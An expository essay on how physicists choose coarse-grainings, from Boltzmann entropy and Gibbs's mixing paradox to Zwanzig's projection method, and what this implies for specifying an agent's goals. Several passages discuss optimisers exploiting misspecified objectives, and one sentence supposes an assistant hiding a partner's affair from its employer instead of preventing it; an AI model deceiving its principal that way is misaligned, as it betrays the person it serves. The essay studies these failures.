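# How Physicists Choose Coarse-Grainings, and What This Implies for Defining Goals over States of the World

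## Microstates, macrostates and goals

Coarse-graining means describing a system at a lower resolution by treating many of its detailed states as one. Physicists do this when they describe a gas by its pressure and temperature rather than the position of each molecule. Anyone who sets a goal does something similar. For example, the goal "keep the room at 20 degrees" specifies a temperature but not the position of every air molecule. Over the past century and a half, physicists have worked out several reasons for preferring one coarse description to another. Do those reasons also help an agent (a person, an organisation, or a machine that pursues an objective) choose the level of detail at which to define its goal? Answering this requires a few definitions, most of which can be introduced using a gas in a box.

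### A gas in a box

The *microstate* of a gas is a complete description of it at one moment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (2023), describing a gas of $n$ molecules this way takes $6n$ numbers, three for each molecule's position and three for its momentum. A *macrovariable* is a quantity, such as pressure or total energy, whose value depends on the microstate but usually doesn't determine it. If two molecules of the same kind trade positions and momenta, the microstate changes but the pressure stays the same.

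A *macrostate* is the set of all microstates that agree on a few chosen macrovariables. Because instruments have finite precision, *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (Goldstein, Lebowitz and colleagues, 2019) rounds each macrovariable to a fixed step and puts two microstates in the same macrostate exactly when all their rounded values match.

The macrostates then form a *partition* of the microstates into *cells*, with each microstate belonging to exactly one cell. The map $f$ that takes each microstate to its cell is a *coarse-graining*, a word also used for the act of choosing such a map. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing consciousness in AI, notes that the macroscopic description still describes the same system, only at a lower resolution.

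Splitting some cells of a partition gives a *refinement* of it. Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, give the example of a fluid, where recording the density in each small region gives a much finer partition than recording only totals for the whole vessel. Two partitions can also be incomparable, with neither refining the other. Different macrovariables can produce the same partition. For an ideal gas with a fixed number of molecules, pressure and volume sort the microstates exactly as temperature and entropy do.

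Entropy itself has a simple meaning in these terms. Goldstein and Lebowitz (2003), in *On the (Boltzmann) Entropy of Nonequilibrium Systems*, state Boltzmann's definition as the logarithm of the number of microstates in a macrostate, or

$$S = k \log W,$$

where $W$ is that number and $k$ is a constant that sets the units. (Positions and momenta vary continuously, so in classical physics $W$ is really a volume in the space of microstates.) Entropy is thus a measure of the size of a cell. Suppose a wall confines a gas to the left half of its box and somebody takes the wall away. Each molecule now has twice the room, so $W$ grows by a factor of $2^n$ and $S$ by $nk \log 2$. Run the other way, the same arithmetic explains why nobody sees the gas gather on the left again. With only 100 molecules, the microstates that have every molecule on the left are about one in $10^{30}$.

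According to Goldstein and colleagues, a single macrostate, thermal equilibrium, usually takes up more than 99.99% of the volume of microstates with a given energy. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boltzmann's counting argument proves only that the equilibrium macrostate is the largest, and in some systems the others together take up more volume. In either case, $W$ depends on where the boundaries between macrostates lie. Goldstein and colleagues grant that different physicists may draw these boundaries differently, and whether that makes macrostates less objective is disputed.

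### When a goal fits a coarse-graining

A *utility function* $U$ is a standard way to define a goal precisely. It assigns a number to each state, with higher numbers for more preferred states. It has the same mathematical form as a macrovariable, since both map microstates to numbers.

That matters because every function on a set induces a partition of the set, as Shalizi and Moore note in an appendix on partitions. Two elements are in the same cell when the function has the same value on both. Pressure partitions the microstates in this way, and so does $U$. We can call the partition induced by $U$ the *value partition*. Each of its cells contains the states that have equal value under the goal. *Learning telic-controllable state representations* (2024) builds on the same construction in machine learning, with an agent's possible experiences in place of microstates.

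Now suppose that someone has already chosen a coarse-graining $f$, and wants to state a goal in terms of its cells alone. This requires a function $V$ on the cells such that

$$U(x) = V(f(x)) \quad \text{for every microstate } x.$$

Such a $V$ exists exactly when $U$ is constant on every cell of $f$. If $V$ exists, two microstates in the same cell have the same $f(x)$, so they must have the same utility. Conversely, if $U$ is constant on each cell, we can define $V$ on that cell to be the shared value. The partition given by $f$ must therefore be the value partition or a refinement of it.

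A system with eight microstates is enough to show the condition both holding and failing. The system has three molecules, and its microstate records only whether each one is in the left half of the box (L) or the right half (R). The goal is to have at least two molecules on the left, so $U$ is 1 for microstates that meet this goal and 0 for the others.

| Microstate | Coarse-graining 1: number on the left | Coarse-graining 2: together or split | $U$ |
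|---|---|---|---|
| LLL | 3 | together | 1 |
| LLR | 2 | split | 1 |
| LRL | 2 | split | 1 |
| RLL | 2 | split | 1 |
| LRR | 1 | split | 0 |
| RLR | 1 | split | 0 |
| RRL | 1 | split | 0 |
| RRR | 0 | together | 0 |

Grouping the microstates by the number on the left gives four cells, of sizes 1, 3, 3 and 1. $U$ is constant on each cell, so the goal fits this coarse-graining, with $V$ equal to 1 for the counts 3 and 2, and 0 for the counts 1 and 0. The coarse-graining is finer than the goal requires, since the value partition has only two cells of four microstates each.

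"Together or split" also has two cells, but it does not fit the goal. LLL and RRR share a cell although one is a success and the other a failure, so no single number for that cell can be right for both. The other cell also mixes successes and failures. The boundaries between the cells are in the wrong places for this goal. The variable is not too coarse, in the sense of having too few cells, because it has as many as the value partition. Someone studying how gases mix might well record this variable.

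A small change to a goal can make a coarse-graining that suited it inadequate. *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities* (2013) defines several tasks over patterns of coloured pixels. In one of them, every pattern with exactly four coloured pixels scores 4 and every other pattern scores 0, so the number of coloured pixels determines the score. In another, the score equals the number of coloured pixels if one row and one column are entirely white, and is otherwise 0. Two patterns with four coloured pixels can then have different scores, so the number of coloured pixels is no longer enough to determine the score.

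Every goal meets the condition when each microstate has its own cell, but only complete indifference meets it when all microstates share one cell. Between these extremes, an exact fit is hard to achieve, and people who build planning systems often accept an approximate one. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) distinguishes exact abstractions, which group states of equal value, from approximate ones, which allow some difference in value within a group and use the size of that difference to measure the abstraction's quality. *Utility-Based Abstraction and Categorization* (2013) gives a procedure that groups states only if, for each available action, the gap between the highest and lowest utility in the group stays below a chosen tolerance.

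### Too fine and too coarse

Although the finest partition accommodates every goal, a goal written as a list of microstates would be impractically long. For one cubic centimetre of argon, Shalizi and Moore put the information in a single microstate at $6.6 \times 10^{20}$ bits, enough to fill some 80 million one-terabyte drives, and the list would need an entry for every possible microstate. By contrast, when temperature, pressure and the number of atoms are fixed, the only macrovariable still free to fluctuate is the internal energy, which takes about 33 bits. People can write a goal as a formula instead, but a formula short enough to write down has to use a few macrovariables, which are quantities computed from the microstate.

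A goal that lists a value for every state can fail badly even when the list is short. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) considers a railway junction with two trains and two switches, which gives four states. People value them at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for the state in which the trains crash, 0. An agent whose list matches the first three values but gives the crash 1.0 is wrong about only one state, yet it will crash the trains if it can bring about whichever state it ranks highest. Cross and colleagues prove that if people value some states more than others and consider none perfect, there is always a single wrong entry that would lead a sufficiently powerful optimiser to the worst state. Twenty switches give over a million states, and any one of them could be the bad entry. This is a worst-case result, and many single errors would be harmless, such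 as ranking the crash even lower. But it shows how accurate a goal must be when someone has to specify it state by state.

A coarser goal can also leave out attributes of the world that people care about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person whose utility depends on $L$ attributes and a machine whose objective includes only some of them. The attributes compete for shared resources. They prove that if the machine's optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because as long as any of it remains, the machine can trade it for more of the attributes in its objective.

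Their example is a system that recommends online content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four values can add up to at most 100. The best possible state has all four at 5, for a total of 20. Now suppose the objective contains only revenue and engagement quality, and no attribute can fall below zero. The system raises those two to about 7.1 each and drives the other two to zero, so the total falls to about 14. In terms of the condition above, the designer's utility is not constant on the cells. For example, the states with revenue and engagement quality both at 5 form one cell, and the total in that cell can be anything from 10 to 20.

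A goal can also be too coarse without leaving out an attribute. Cross and colleagues report an objection from Neth's 2026 review of the model that a simplified goal might depend on every attribute and still be simpler than what people actually value. They built a similar model to cover such goals and found that catastrophic goals can exist there too, under a condition they work out.

### What "the right level" can mean

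It is tempting at this point to look for a level somewhere in the middle that is right for a given goal. But "the right level" runs together three questions:

- Which differences between states matter to the goal?
- Which differences must an agent track in order to predict and plan?
- Which differences can people state and communicate?

In heating a house, the variables people care about differ from those a controller must track and those used to set the goal. The residents care about warmth, and probably also about draughts, damp and the bill. A good controller has to track the outside temperature and the heat stored in the walls, which the residents may not care about. The thermostat dial lets them set only one number, the target temperature.

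The value partition records the distinctions that matter for a goal, and for everyday goals it can be very coarse. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) gives satisfying hunger as an example of a goal that concerns an abstract state of affairs and not its fine detail. The partition also changes with the goal. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025), six routes to a park count as a single state for someone who only wants to get there, but not for someone who also wants coffee on the way.

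Predicting a system can require distinctions that don't affect utility. Suppose a goal depends only on where a particle is at each moment. The present position then determines the present utility but, as Shalizi and Moore point out for a particle moving at constant velocity, not the next position. Predicting that also requires the velocity or an earlier position. An agent that wants the particle in a certain place must therefore track its velocity, even though two states that differ only in velocity have equal utility. Utility can also depend on distinctions that don't help with prediction. The owner of a wedding ring may care a great deal whether it is the original or an exact duplicate, though knowing which it is doesn't help predict how the ring will wear.

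Communication has limits of its own. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, imagines a programmer who wants a machine to promote happiness. No programming language has "happiness" among its basic terms, so the programmer must define it, and must go on defining the words of the definition until only mathematical operations and memory addresses remain. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, put the difficulty in terms of bits. A designer with true preferences $r^*$ sends a message of $k$ bits, and the agent constructs its objective $\hat r$ from that message alone. Then

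$$k \geq I(r^*; \hat r),$$

where the right-hand side is the mutual information, the number of bits that the objective carries about the true preferences. Marklund and colleagues argue that a safe objective for a highly capable agent in a complex environment would need an impractically large number of them. The designer may recognise a good outcome on sight, and the agent may predict perfectly well which actions lead to it, and the message can still be too short to single it out.

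## Choosing variables by what can be measured and controlled

The most down-to-earth explanation of why physicists describe a gas by its pressure, volume and temperature is that they can measure and change these quantities. Laboratories have gauges, pistons and heaters, but no tool that sets the position of each molecule. If that is the whole explanation, the choice of macrovariables depends on the physicist's equipment as much as on the gas, and someone with better equipment may need different ones. The best argument for this view comes from an old puzzle about mixing gases.

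### Gibbs on mixing

J. Willard Gibbs, one of the founders of statistical mechanics, dealt with the puzzle in the 1870s. The physicist Jaynes (1992) reconstructed Gibbs's argument in *The Gibbs Paradox*, and describes the result as about half quotation and half his own editing.

Suppose a box has a wall down the middle and a different gas in each half, at the same temperature and pressure. When the wall is removed, the gases mix. For $n$ moles in total, the entropy rises by $nR \ln 2$, where $R$ is the gas constant, 8.314 joules per kelvin per mole. (A mole is about $6 \times 10^{23}$ molecules.) The rise is the same for any two different gases. If both halves hold the same gas, the molecules mix just as thoroughly, but the entropy doesn't rise. The puzzle is why the rise stays at $nR \ln 2$ for pairs of gases that are more and more alike, then drops to zero when the gases are identical.

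Gibbs's answer depends on what it means to undo the mixing. With two different gases, it means getting every molecule of the first gas back into the left half, though not to its exact former position. That takes work, or some other change outside the box. With a single gas, it means putting the wall back. Each half then has the same pressure, temperature and composition as before, and the molecules that began on the left don't have to return there. The jump comes from a change in what the experimenter counts as the original state, not from any difference in how the molecules behave.

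Gibbs then considers two gases that behave identically inside the box and differ only in some other environment. Their mixing could match the mixing of a single gas with itself down to the path of every atom, yet the entropy would rise only when the gases are different. Entropy, unlike energy, therefore can't be a property of the microstate alone. It is a property of a state that the experimenter specifies with a few macrovariables, seldom more than four by Jaynes's count.

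Boltzmann's formula $S = k \log W$ leads to the same conclusion, since $W$ depends on the choice of macrovariables. Two experimenters who choose different variables can place the same microstate in cells of different sizes, and so assign it different entropies without either making an error. Jaynes (1965), in *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies*, gives the example of a crystal of Rochelle salt. One set of experiments uses temperature, pressure and volume, and another uses temperature, strain and electric polarization. Each set has its own entropy function, so "the entropy of the crystal" has no meaning until someone specifies the variables.

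### Two kinds of argon

To show that the choice of variables has physical consequences, Jaynes works out a case in which it affects how much work someone can get. Suppose that argon, unknown to us, comes in two kinds, A1 and A2. They are identical except that only A2 dissolves in Whifnium, an imaginary element that nobody in the story has discovered yet.

Until somebody does, nobody can prepare a bottle of pure A1 or tell whether they have one. Physicists today assign zero entropy change to mixing argon with argon, and every measurement they can make is consistent with that.

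After the discovery, a chemist can put half a mole of A1 in the left half of a box and half a mole of A2 in the right. If a fraction $f$ of the $n$ moles is A1, and each gas starts with its proportionate share of the volume, the entropy of mixing is

$$\Delta S = -nR\,[\,f \ln f + (1-f)\ln(1-f)\,].$$

With $n = 1$ and $f = \tfrac{1}{2}$, this is $R \ln 2$, or about 5.76 joules per kelvin. If the gases could mix reversibly at a constant temperature $T$, the available work would be $T\Delta S$, or about 1.73 kilojoules at 300 K.

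To collect this work, the chemist places a movable piston of Whifnium next to the wall and then removes the wall. A2 passes through the piston until its pressure is the same on both sides, so it exerts no net push. A1 can't get through, so it drives the piston slowly to the right while heat flows in from the surroundings to keep the temperature steady. This yields about 0.86 kilojoules, half the maximum that thermodynamics allows, because A2 spread out freely and did no work. Getting the other half requires a piston made of a second imaginary element, Whafnium, which lets A1 through and blocks A2. With both pistons, the chemist gets the full 1.73 kilojoules, while someone without them gets no work from the same box.

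The chemist is using a refinement, as described in the previous section, because adding the amount of A1 on the left to the list of macrovariables splits the old macrostate into many smaller ones. The cell for "all the A1 on the left, all the A2 on the right" is smaller than the old cell by a factor of roughly $2^N$, where $N$ is the number of molecules. For one mole, the corresponding entropy difference is $k \ln 2^N$, the same 5.76 joules per kelvin. McGlynn (2025), in *Reminder of Jaynes' views on two key issues of Gibbsian statistical mechanics*, describes the case as two thermodynamic systems within one physical system. A chemist who has both pistons but doesn't use them can still assign zero entropy to the mixing and predict every result correctly.

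### A staged violation of the second law

The chemist can now appear to violate the second law of thermodynamics in front of a colleague who has never heard of Whifnium. Under this law, total entropy never falls, so nobody can turn heat from a single source entirely into work with no other effect. The chemist runs the two pistons with the box in contact with a large heat bath at 300 K. The argon ends with the same temperature, pressure and energy as it had at the start, so it seems unchanged to the colleague. But the bath has lost 1.73 kilojoules of heat, and that energy has lifted a weight. The bath's entropy has fallen by 5.76 joules per kelvin, and the colleague can see no increase elsewhere to make up for it.

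The chemist sees no violation, because the argon's entropy, calculated with the longer list of variables, rose by exactly as much as the bath's fell. But a third person could produce an apparent violation for the chemist in the same way, if they knew that A2 was itself a mixture of two kinds and had a piston that separates them.

Jaynes concludes that the usual statement of the second law of thermodynamics is too strong. In his version, nobody can *reproducibly* lower the entropy by manipulating the macrovariables that define it. An experimenter who sees entropy fall should therefore look for a variable missing from the list of macrovariables before concluding that the law has failed.

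He adds that a trickster could break any stronger law. Wallace (2023) argues in *Thermodynamics with and without irreversibility* that this goes too far. He accepts that the statement that entropy never falls depends on the choice of coarse-graining, but separates it from the statement that no process which can be repeated indefinitely extracts energy from a single heat bath. This second statement doesn't refer to macrovariables. Wallace derives it from the fact that microscopic dynamics conserve volume in the space of microstates, so it applies even to an agent who controls every molecule. The argon trick is consistent with this. Once A1 and A2 have mixed, the pistons yield no more work, and separating the gases again takes at least the 1.73 kilojoules that mixing them produced, so the trickster gains no net work by repeating the trick.

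### Thermodynamics as a theory of control

Jaynes often writes as if the extra work came from extra information. Zhang (2026) takes this further in *Classical Resolution of the Gibbs Paradox from the Equal Probability Principle*, treating entropy as a measure of ignorance and arguing that the relevant information is which particles started on which side. On Zhang's account, someone who knew this could extract work even from a single gas, given a membrane that let through only the particles from one side.

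But the result also depends on having the membrane. Wallace retells the argon story with real isotopes, chlorine-35 and chlorine-37, and two experimenters. Bob has membranes that pass one isotope and block the other, and Alice has none. If both learn that all the chlorine-35 is in the left-hand box and all the chlorine-37 is in the right, Bob can extract work but Alice can't. If instead each box already holds an even mixture, or if Bob doesn't know which isotope is on which side, he does no better than Alice. Extracting work this way requires both the ability to control something and enough information about its state to use that ability.

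Wallace generalizes this into a framework where a coarse-graining represents the limits of an agent's control. An operation is compatible with a coarse-graining if it leads to the same coarse result whether it starts from the exact state or from a version with the fine detail smoothed away. Each coarse-graining has its own entropy, which compatible operations can't lower. Bob can lower the entropy Alice assigns because his membranes are incompatible with her coarse-graining. Wallace holds that there is no fact about whose entropy is right, only an entropy appropriate to each set of operations.

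Myrvold (2020), in *The Science of ΘΔcs*, reaches a similar position from the notion of a *manipulable variable*. (The odd title is an abbreviation of "thermo-dynamics" that James Clerk Maxwell used.) A variable counts as manipulable in an investigation if the investigator treats it as given from outside the system and considers a range of values for it. The position of a piston is the standard example. Myrvold then fixes a set $\mathcal{M}$ of possible manipulations and defines the entropy difference between two states as

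$$S_{\mathcal{M}}(a \to b) = \sup_{M} \sum_i \frac{Q_i}{T_i},$$

where $M$ runs over the manipulations in $\mathcal{M}$ that lead from $a$ to $b$, $Q_i$ is the heat that the system takes in from a reservoir at temperature $T_i$, and "sup" means the least upper bound. For the argon, let $a$ be the unmixed state and $b$ the mixed one. If $\mathcal{M}$ includes the two pistons, the system can take in up to 1.73 kilojoules at 300 K on the way, so the difference is 5.76 joules per kelvin. Without the pistons the best anyone can do is zero.

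Myrvold denies that this makes entropy a matter of opinion, because once $\mathcal{M}$ is fixed, physics alone determines how the system responds. "Manipulable" also doesn't have to mean manipulable by people. Climate modellers, for example, vary volcanic emissions to see what difference they make, though nobody can control a volcano. Robertson and Prunkl (2023), in *Is Thermodynamics Subjective?*, compare the situation to special relativity, where the time between two events depends on the frame of reference but everyone agrees on what it is in any given frame. Similarly, Alice can work out the entropy that Bob should assign. This seems right, and it matters for goals too, because a description can depend on what an agent can measure and control without being a matter of opinion.

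### Are the limits of measurement enough?

On a cruder version of this view, physicists may group microstates together just because no instrument is precise enough to tell them apart. Robertson (2018), in *Asymmetry, Abstraction, and Autonomy*, calls this the most common justification of coarse-graining in the literature and rejects it for two reasons.

Imprecise measurement isn't sufficient to justify a choice of variables. A set of variables can match what our instruments resolve and still be useless for prediction, because its future values depend on details it leaves out. Imprecision isn't necessary either. If it were, physicists would have to find out the resolution of their devices before choosing a coarse-graining, and they don't. For example, they derive an equation for a dilute gas by discarding the correlations between molecules, without considering how precisely anyone can measure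 the gas. Robertson doubts that better microscopes would change this choice. Her own criterion is that the chosen variables should have autonomous dynamics.

Defenders of the experimenter's view can answer the first point by noting that Jaynes never held that any measurable set of variables will do. On his account, the experimenter may choose freely, but the entropy will obey a second law only if the chosen variables have reproducible connections among them, such as the equation that links the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. The reply works, but it weakens their view, because reproducible connections are a fact about the gas and not about the instruments. Measurement and control determine which variables are candidates, and the choice among those candidates has to depend on something else.

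On the second point, the two sides are partly addressing different questions. Robertson wants to explain what a gas does when left alone, such as why it spreads out and stays spread out. Wallace asks what an agent can make a gas do, and we should expect the answer to depend on the agent's tools. The objection also fits Jaynes poorly, because he dismissed averaging probabilities over small cells as artificial and based his account on the variables that an experimenter manipulates. Robertson herself grants that which variables we find useful depends on what we can measure and manipulate. The objection therefore defeats the appeal to imprecise instruments, but the appeal to control still holds as a narrower account of which variables matter for intervening.

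### Goals and the agent's means

This narrower form might seem to suit goals well, because a goal is supposed to guide action, and it can't do that if no available action affects how well it is met. Before the discovery of Whifnium, the goal "gather all the A1 in the left half of the box" would have given a chemist no reason to do one thing over another.

Let $x$ stand for what the agent can affect and $y$ for what it can't. If the utility function has the form $U(x,y) = g(x) + h(y)$, then $h(y)$ adds the same expected amount to every option, and the agent can drop it without changing its choices. But many utility functions don't separate this way. A cook can't alter a guest's nut allergy, yet the allergy determines whether a walnut cake is a good thing to serve, so $y$ has to stay in the goal. A goal needs at least one variable that the agent can affect, but it can also include variables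 that the agent can't.

Measurability is a worse test. Most people would not want a life in which their partner deceives them for thirty years and they never find out, even if it looked and felt from the inside exactly like one with a faithful partner. The two lives fall into the same cell of any partition based on what the deceived person can observe, but into different cells of that person's value partition. By the condition in the previous section, the goal therefore doesn't fit the observable variables. Such goals are common. For example, parents who write wills care about what happens to their children after their own deaths, when they will observe nothing.

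People can act on preferences about things they can't detect, so these preferences are not idle, as a defender might claim. The parents can act now to affect an outcome they will never see, and a person can choose a partner partly for honesty. Such preferences also matter a great deal when someone else is acting on the person's behalf. An assistant told to bring about the best life *as far as its employer can tell* would have no reason to prevent the affair rather than hide it.

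Robertson and Prunkl point out that what is practically possible changes with technology. In the nineteenth century, reversing the motions of a system's particles was only a thought experiment. Experimenters can now do something close to it, at least for magnetic spins, in what physicists call a spin-echo experiment. This is harmless for entropy, because the old variables still give correct answers about the old manipulations. But a goal defined by what we can currently measure and control would have to change with each new instrument, and the instrument wouldn't determine how. When a new measurement splits a cell in two, the agent could give both halves the old value or start to prefer one of them, and the physics favours neither choice.

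Before anyone could detect bacteria, a town that wanted safe drinking water could check only whether the water looked, smelled and tasted clean. The townspeople had always wanted water that didn't make them ill, and bacterial tests gave them a better way to get it. If a goal contains only the variables that the agent can currently measure, then the tests changed what the town wanted, which would be an odd description. Under the same rule, a factory could remove pollution from its goals by breaking the sensor in the river.

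One could try to rescue the principle by loosening it. Myrvold allows $\mathcal{M}$ to include manipulations that people can't feasibly carry out, so one could define goals over whatever a better-equipped agent could observe or change. Those goals could again cover the hidden affair and the bacteria. But it is unclear how much better equipped the agent should be. Each addition to $\mathcal{M}$ can require a finer partition, and the limit is Wallace's agent with complete control, whose only compatible coarse-graining discards nothing. That agent could pursue any goal, and its powers would give it no reason to choose one level of description over another.

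## Choosing variables whose behaviour can be predicted from themselves

Even an agent that could measure and move every molecule would have a reason to talk about temperature, because temperature obeys laws of its own. A physicist who knows the temperature at each point of a metal bar can predict how the heat will spread without knowing what any atom is doing. A set of variables has *autonomous dynamics* when its future depends only on its own present values and not on the discarded detail. Robertson prefers this criterion to imprecise measurement. Most sets of variables don't have autonomous dynamics, and a method that the physicist Robert Zwanzig published around 1960 shows what conditions a set must meet to have them.

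### Zwanzig's equation

Zwanzig starts from a probability distribution $\rho$ over microstates. The microscopic laws determine how it changes:

$$\frac{\partial \rho}{\partial t} = L\rho,$$

where $L$ is an operator that stands for those laws. A coarse-graining enters as a projection $P$, an operation that removes some of the information in $\rho$ and does nothing more when applied again. It splits $\rho$ into a kept part $\rho_K = P\rho$ and a discarded part $\rho_D = Q\rho$, where $Q = 1 - P$. (The physics literature calls them relevant and irrelevant.) For example, $P$ might average the probability within each cell of a partition. The kept part then records how much probability each cell has, and the discarded part records how it varies inside the cell.

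Applying $P$ and $Q$ in turn to the law for $\rho$ gives two linked equations:

$$\frac{\partial \rho_K}{\partial t} = PL\rho_K + PL\rho_D, \qquad \frac{\partial \rho_D}{\partial t} = QL\rho_K + QL\rho_D.$$

To get rid of $\rho_D$, we solve the right-hand equation for it, treating $\rho_K$ as a given input:

$$\rho_D(t) = e^{tQL}\rho_D(0) + \int_0^t e^{sQL}\,QL\,\rho_K(t-s)\,ds.$$

Substituting this into the left-hand equation gives

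$$\frac{\partial \rho_K}{\partial t} = PL\rho_K(t) + \int_0^t M(s)\,\rho_K(t-s)\,ds + PL\,e^{tQL}\rho_D(0), \qquad M(s) = PL\,e^{sQL}\,QL.$$

This equation is exact and holds for any choice of $P$. The integral is the *memory term*. The kept part affected the discarded part at a time $s$ ago, and that effect has since evolved and now influences the kept part. The kept part's evolution therefore depends on its past values as well as its present ones. The final term is the influence of the discarded detail present at the start.

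Two assumptions turn this into a closed equation. One is that there is no discarded information at the start, so $\rho_D(0) = 0$ and the final term vanishes. The other is that memory fades fast: $M(s)$ drops to almost nothing within a short time $\tau$, and $\rho_K$ barely changes in that time. We can then replace $\rho_K(t-s)$ with $\rho_K(t)$ and extend the integral to infinity:

$$\frac{\partial \rho_K}{\partial t} = \left[PL + \int_0^\infty M(s)\,ds\right]\rho_K(t).$$

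The right-hand side now contains nothing but the present kept part. Equations for radioactive decay and for diffusion in dilute gases are special cases.

The same algebra works on a system small enough to follow by hand. Take an unheated stone house, and let $a$ and $w$ be the temperatures of its air and its walls, in degrees above the temperature outdoors. With time in hours, suppose that

$$\frac{da}{dt} = 6(w - a), \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = 0.06(a - w) - 0.02w.$$

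The air reaches the walls' temperature in about ten minutes. The walls hold a hundred times as much heat as the air and slowly lose it to the outdoors. If we keep only the walls, the memory fades in about ten minutes, and the walls hardly change in that time. We can therefore set $a = w$, which leaves $dw/dt = -0.02w$. Under this law, which doesn't involve the air, the walls lose 2% of their excess temperature per hour.

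If we track the air temperature and ignore the wall temperature, the memory takes about twelve hours to fade, while the air temperature can change in minutes. Two such houses might both have air 15 degrees warmer than outdoors. In the first, the walls are also 15 degrees warmer than outdoors. In the second, the walls are only 5 degrees warmer, but someone has just run a fan heater. Half an hour after the heater goes off, the air in the first house is still about 15 degrees warmer than outdoors, while the air in the second is less than 6 degrees warmer. The same physics governs both houses, but air temperature has no closed law here because its current value isn't enough to predict how it will change.

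For real gases and liquids, the fast fading is harder to establish. Ideally, physicists would derive it from the large number of particles and their chaotic motion. According to the lecture notes *Projection Operator The Mori-Zwanzig method of projection operators* (2025), nobody has fully done this, so in practice physicists postulate the fast fading. Widder and Schilling (2026) point out in *Generalised Langevin Dynamics* that the derivation of the exact equation is rigorous for a simpler projection due to Hazime Mori, but that for Zwanzig's projection nobody has proved that the evolution of the discarded part, written $e^{tQL}$ above, is uniquely defined.

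One plausible explanation for why memory fades is that collisions turn information about the kept variables into correlations between pairs of molecules, and later collisions spread it into correlations among ever larger groups. te Vrugt (2021), in *Understanding probability and irreversibility in the Mori-Zwanzig projection operator formalism*, takes this explanation from the physicist H. Dieter Zeh. In a big system, the information takes almost forever to return to the kept variables, but an isolated system eventually returns close to its starting state, and the memory must then revive. Even when memory fades fast, the closed equation is only approximate. Exact autonomy is a stronger condition that must hold whatever the particular state, as *Thermodynamic Irreversibility from Inaccessible Endogenous Quantum Histories* (2026) notes.

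### Coarse-graining at every step or only at the end

There is a way to test a coarse-graining without looking inside the memory term. Suppose we want the kept part at a later time $t$. We can evolve the full distribution exactly and apply $P$ once, at the end. Or we can apply $P$ at the start, evolve for a short time $\Delta t$, apply $P$ again, and repeat, throwing away detail at every step. The coarse-graining passes if both routes give the same answer:

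$$P\,e^{tL}\rho = \left(P\,e^{\Delta t\,L}\right)^n P\rho, \qquad t = n\,\Delta t.$$

Physicists and philosophers usually draw the two routes as the sides of a square and say that the diagram *commutes* when both give the same result. The same coarse-graining $P$ can pass this test with one starting distribution and fail it with another. Te Vrugt derives two conditions for passing. Coarse-graining at every step shortens the memory integral to a length of $\Delta t$, so the memory must fade within that time. The detail discarded at the start must also have no effect. These are Zwanzig's two assumptions, and because both must hold, a simple starting state is not enough without fast-fading memory.

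In the spin echo, which Erwin Hahn discovered in 1950, a sample's total magnetism can't be predicted from its current value alone. In a magnetic field, the spins of atomic nuclei rotate like tops. When they are aligned, their magnetism adds up to a measurable signal. But the field is never perfectly even, so some spins rotate faster than others, and they fan out until the signal disappears. A radio pulse then flips them so that the fastest spins are furthest behind. Each spin keeps its own speed, so the fast ones catch up and the signal returns as an echo.

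Now suppose the kept variable is the total magnetization. Someone who follows every spin and adds them up only at the end predicts the echo. But coarse-graining at every step discards the record of which spins are ahead and which are behind, so by the time of the pulse, someone using this method has a magnetization of zero and no reason to expect it to change.

Some philosophers and physicists have concluded from the spin echo that coarse-graining is unsound in general. Robertson replies that nobody should expect it to work when the discarded correlations determine what happens next. That seems right, but her only explanation for why such cases are so rare is that "nature is kind". Physicists find autonomy in particular systems, with no guarantee that it will be there.

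### Why autonomy might justify a choice

Robertson distinguishes abstraction from distortion to answer the common complaint that coarse-graining falsifies the true distribution. A frictionless plane is a deliberate distortion, and putting the friction back makes the description more accurate. She calls coarse-graining an abstraction because it leaves something out, which doesn't necessarily make what remains false. We know exactly what it omits, and if we put $\rho_D$ back, we lose the closed equation that made the description useful.

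Most ways of omitting detail produce nothing useful. Robertson's example is the centre of mass of the population of Cambridge, a well-defined macrovariable that ignores where any individual is. There is no law for calculating its future position from its current one. The only way to find out where it will be in an hour is to follow everyone around the city and average their positions again, so the abstraction saves no work.

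The centre of mass of a kicked football does have such a law. Robertson (2021) gives this example in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn’t physics matter more?*, where she notes that Newton's equations describe the ball's path without referring to its molecules. The two centres of mass are the same kind of average, but their parts behave differently, which is why she regards autonomy as a fact about the world and not about the person describing it.

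Her other example is John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. A fixed rule determines a cell's next state from how many of its eight neighbours are on. Certain small patterns, called gliders, reappear one cell further along a diagonal every four steps. Anyone who knows where a glider is can work out that it will be 100 cells away after 400 steps, without updating the cells. The diagram commutes because running the cells and then looking for the glider gives the same answer as moving the glider directly.

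This works only until another object hits the glider. In the later paper, Robertson accordingly treats autonomy as a matter of degree. If $B$ is the present macrostate, $b$ the exact microstate and $A$ a later macrostate, she requires that

$$P(A \mid B, b) \approx P(A \mid B).$$

Once we know the current macrostate, learning the microstate hardly changes the probabilities for the next macrostate. The microstate still matters, since it determines which macrostate the system is in. The law can also be probabilistic, as with a coin that lands heads half the time.

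Autonomy also explains part of the second law of thermodynamics. Goldstein and Lebowitz consider a deterministic law that takes macrostate $M_1$ to macrostate $M_2$. Nearly every microstate in $M_1$ must then end up in $M_2$. Since the microscopic laws preserve volume in the space of microstates, $M_2$ must have at least as much volume as $M_1$, so its entropy $k \log W$, where $W$ is that volume, can't be lower. Entropy therefore can't decrease for any macrovariables that follow such a law.

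### Which variables pass

The most reliable candidates are densities of conserved quantities. The energy in one region of a liquid can change only by flowing across the region's boundary, which takes much longer than a molecular collision when the region contains billions of molecules. The same holds for particle number and momentum. Goldstein and Lebowitz identify these slowly varying local quantities as the ones with closed equations of the kind used in fluid dynamics.

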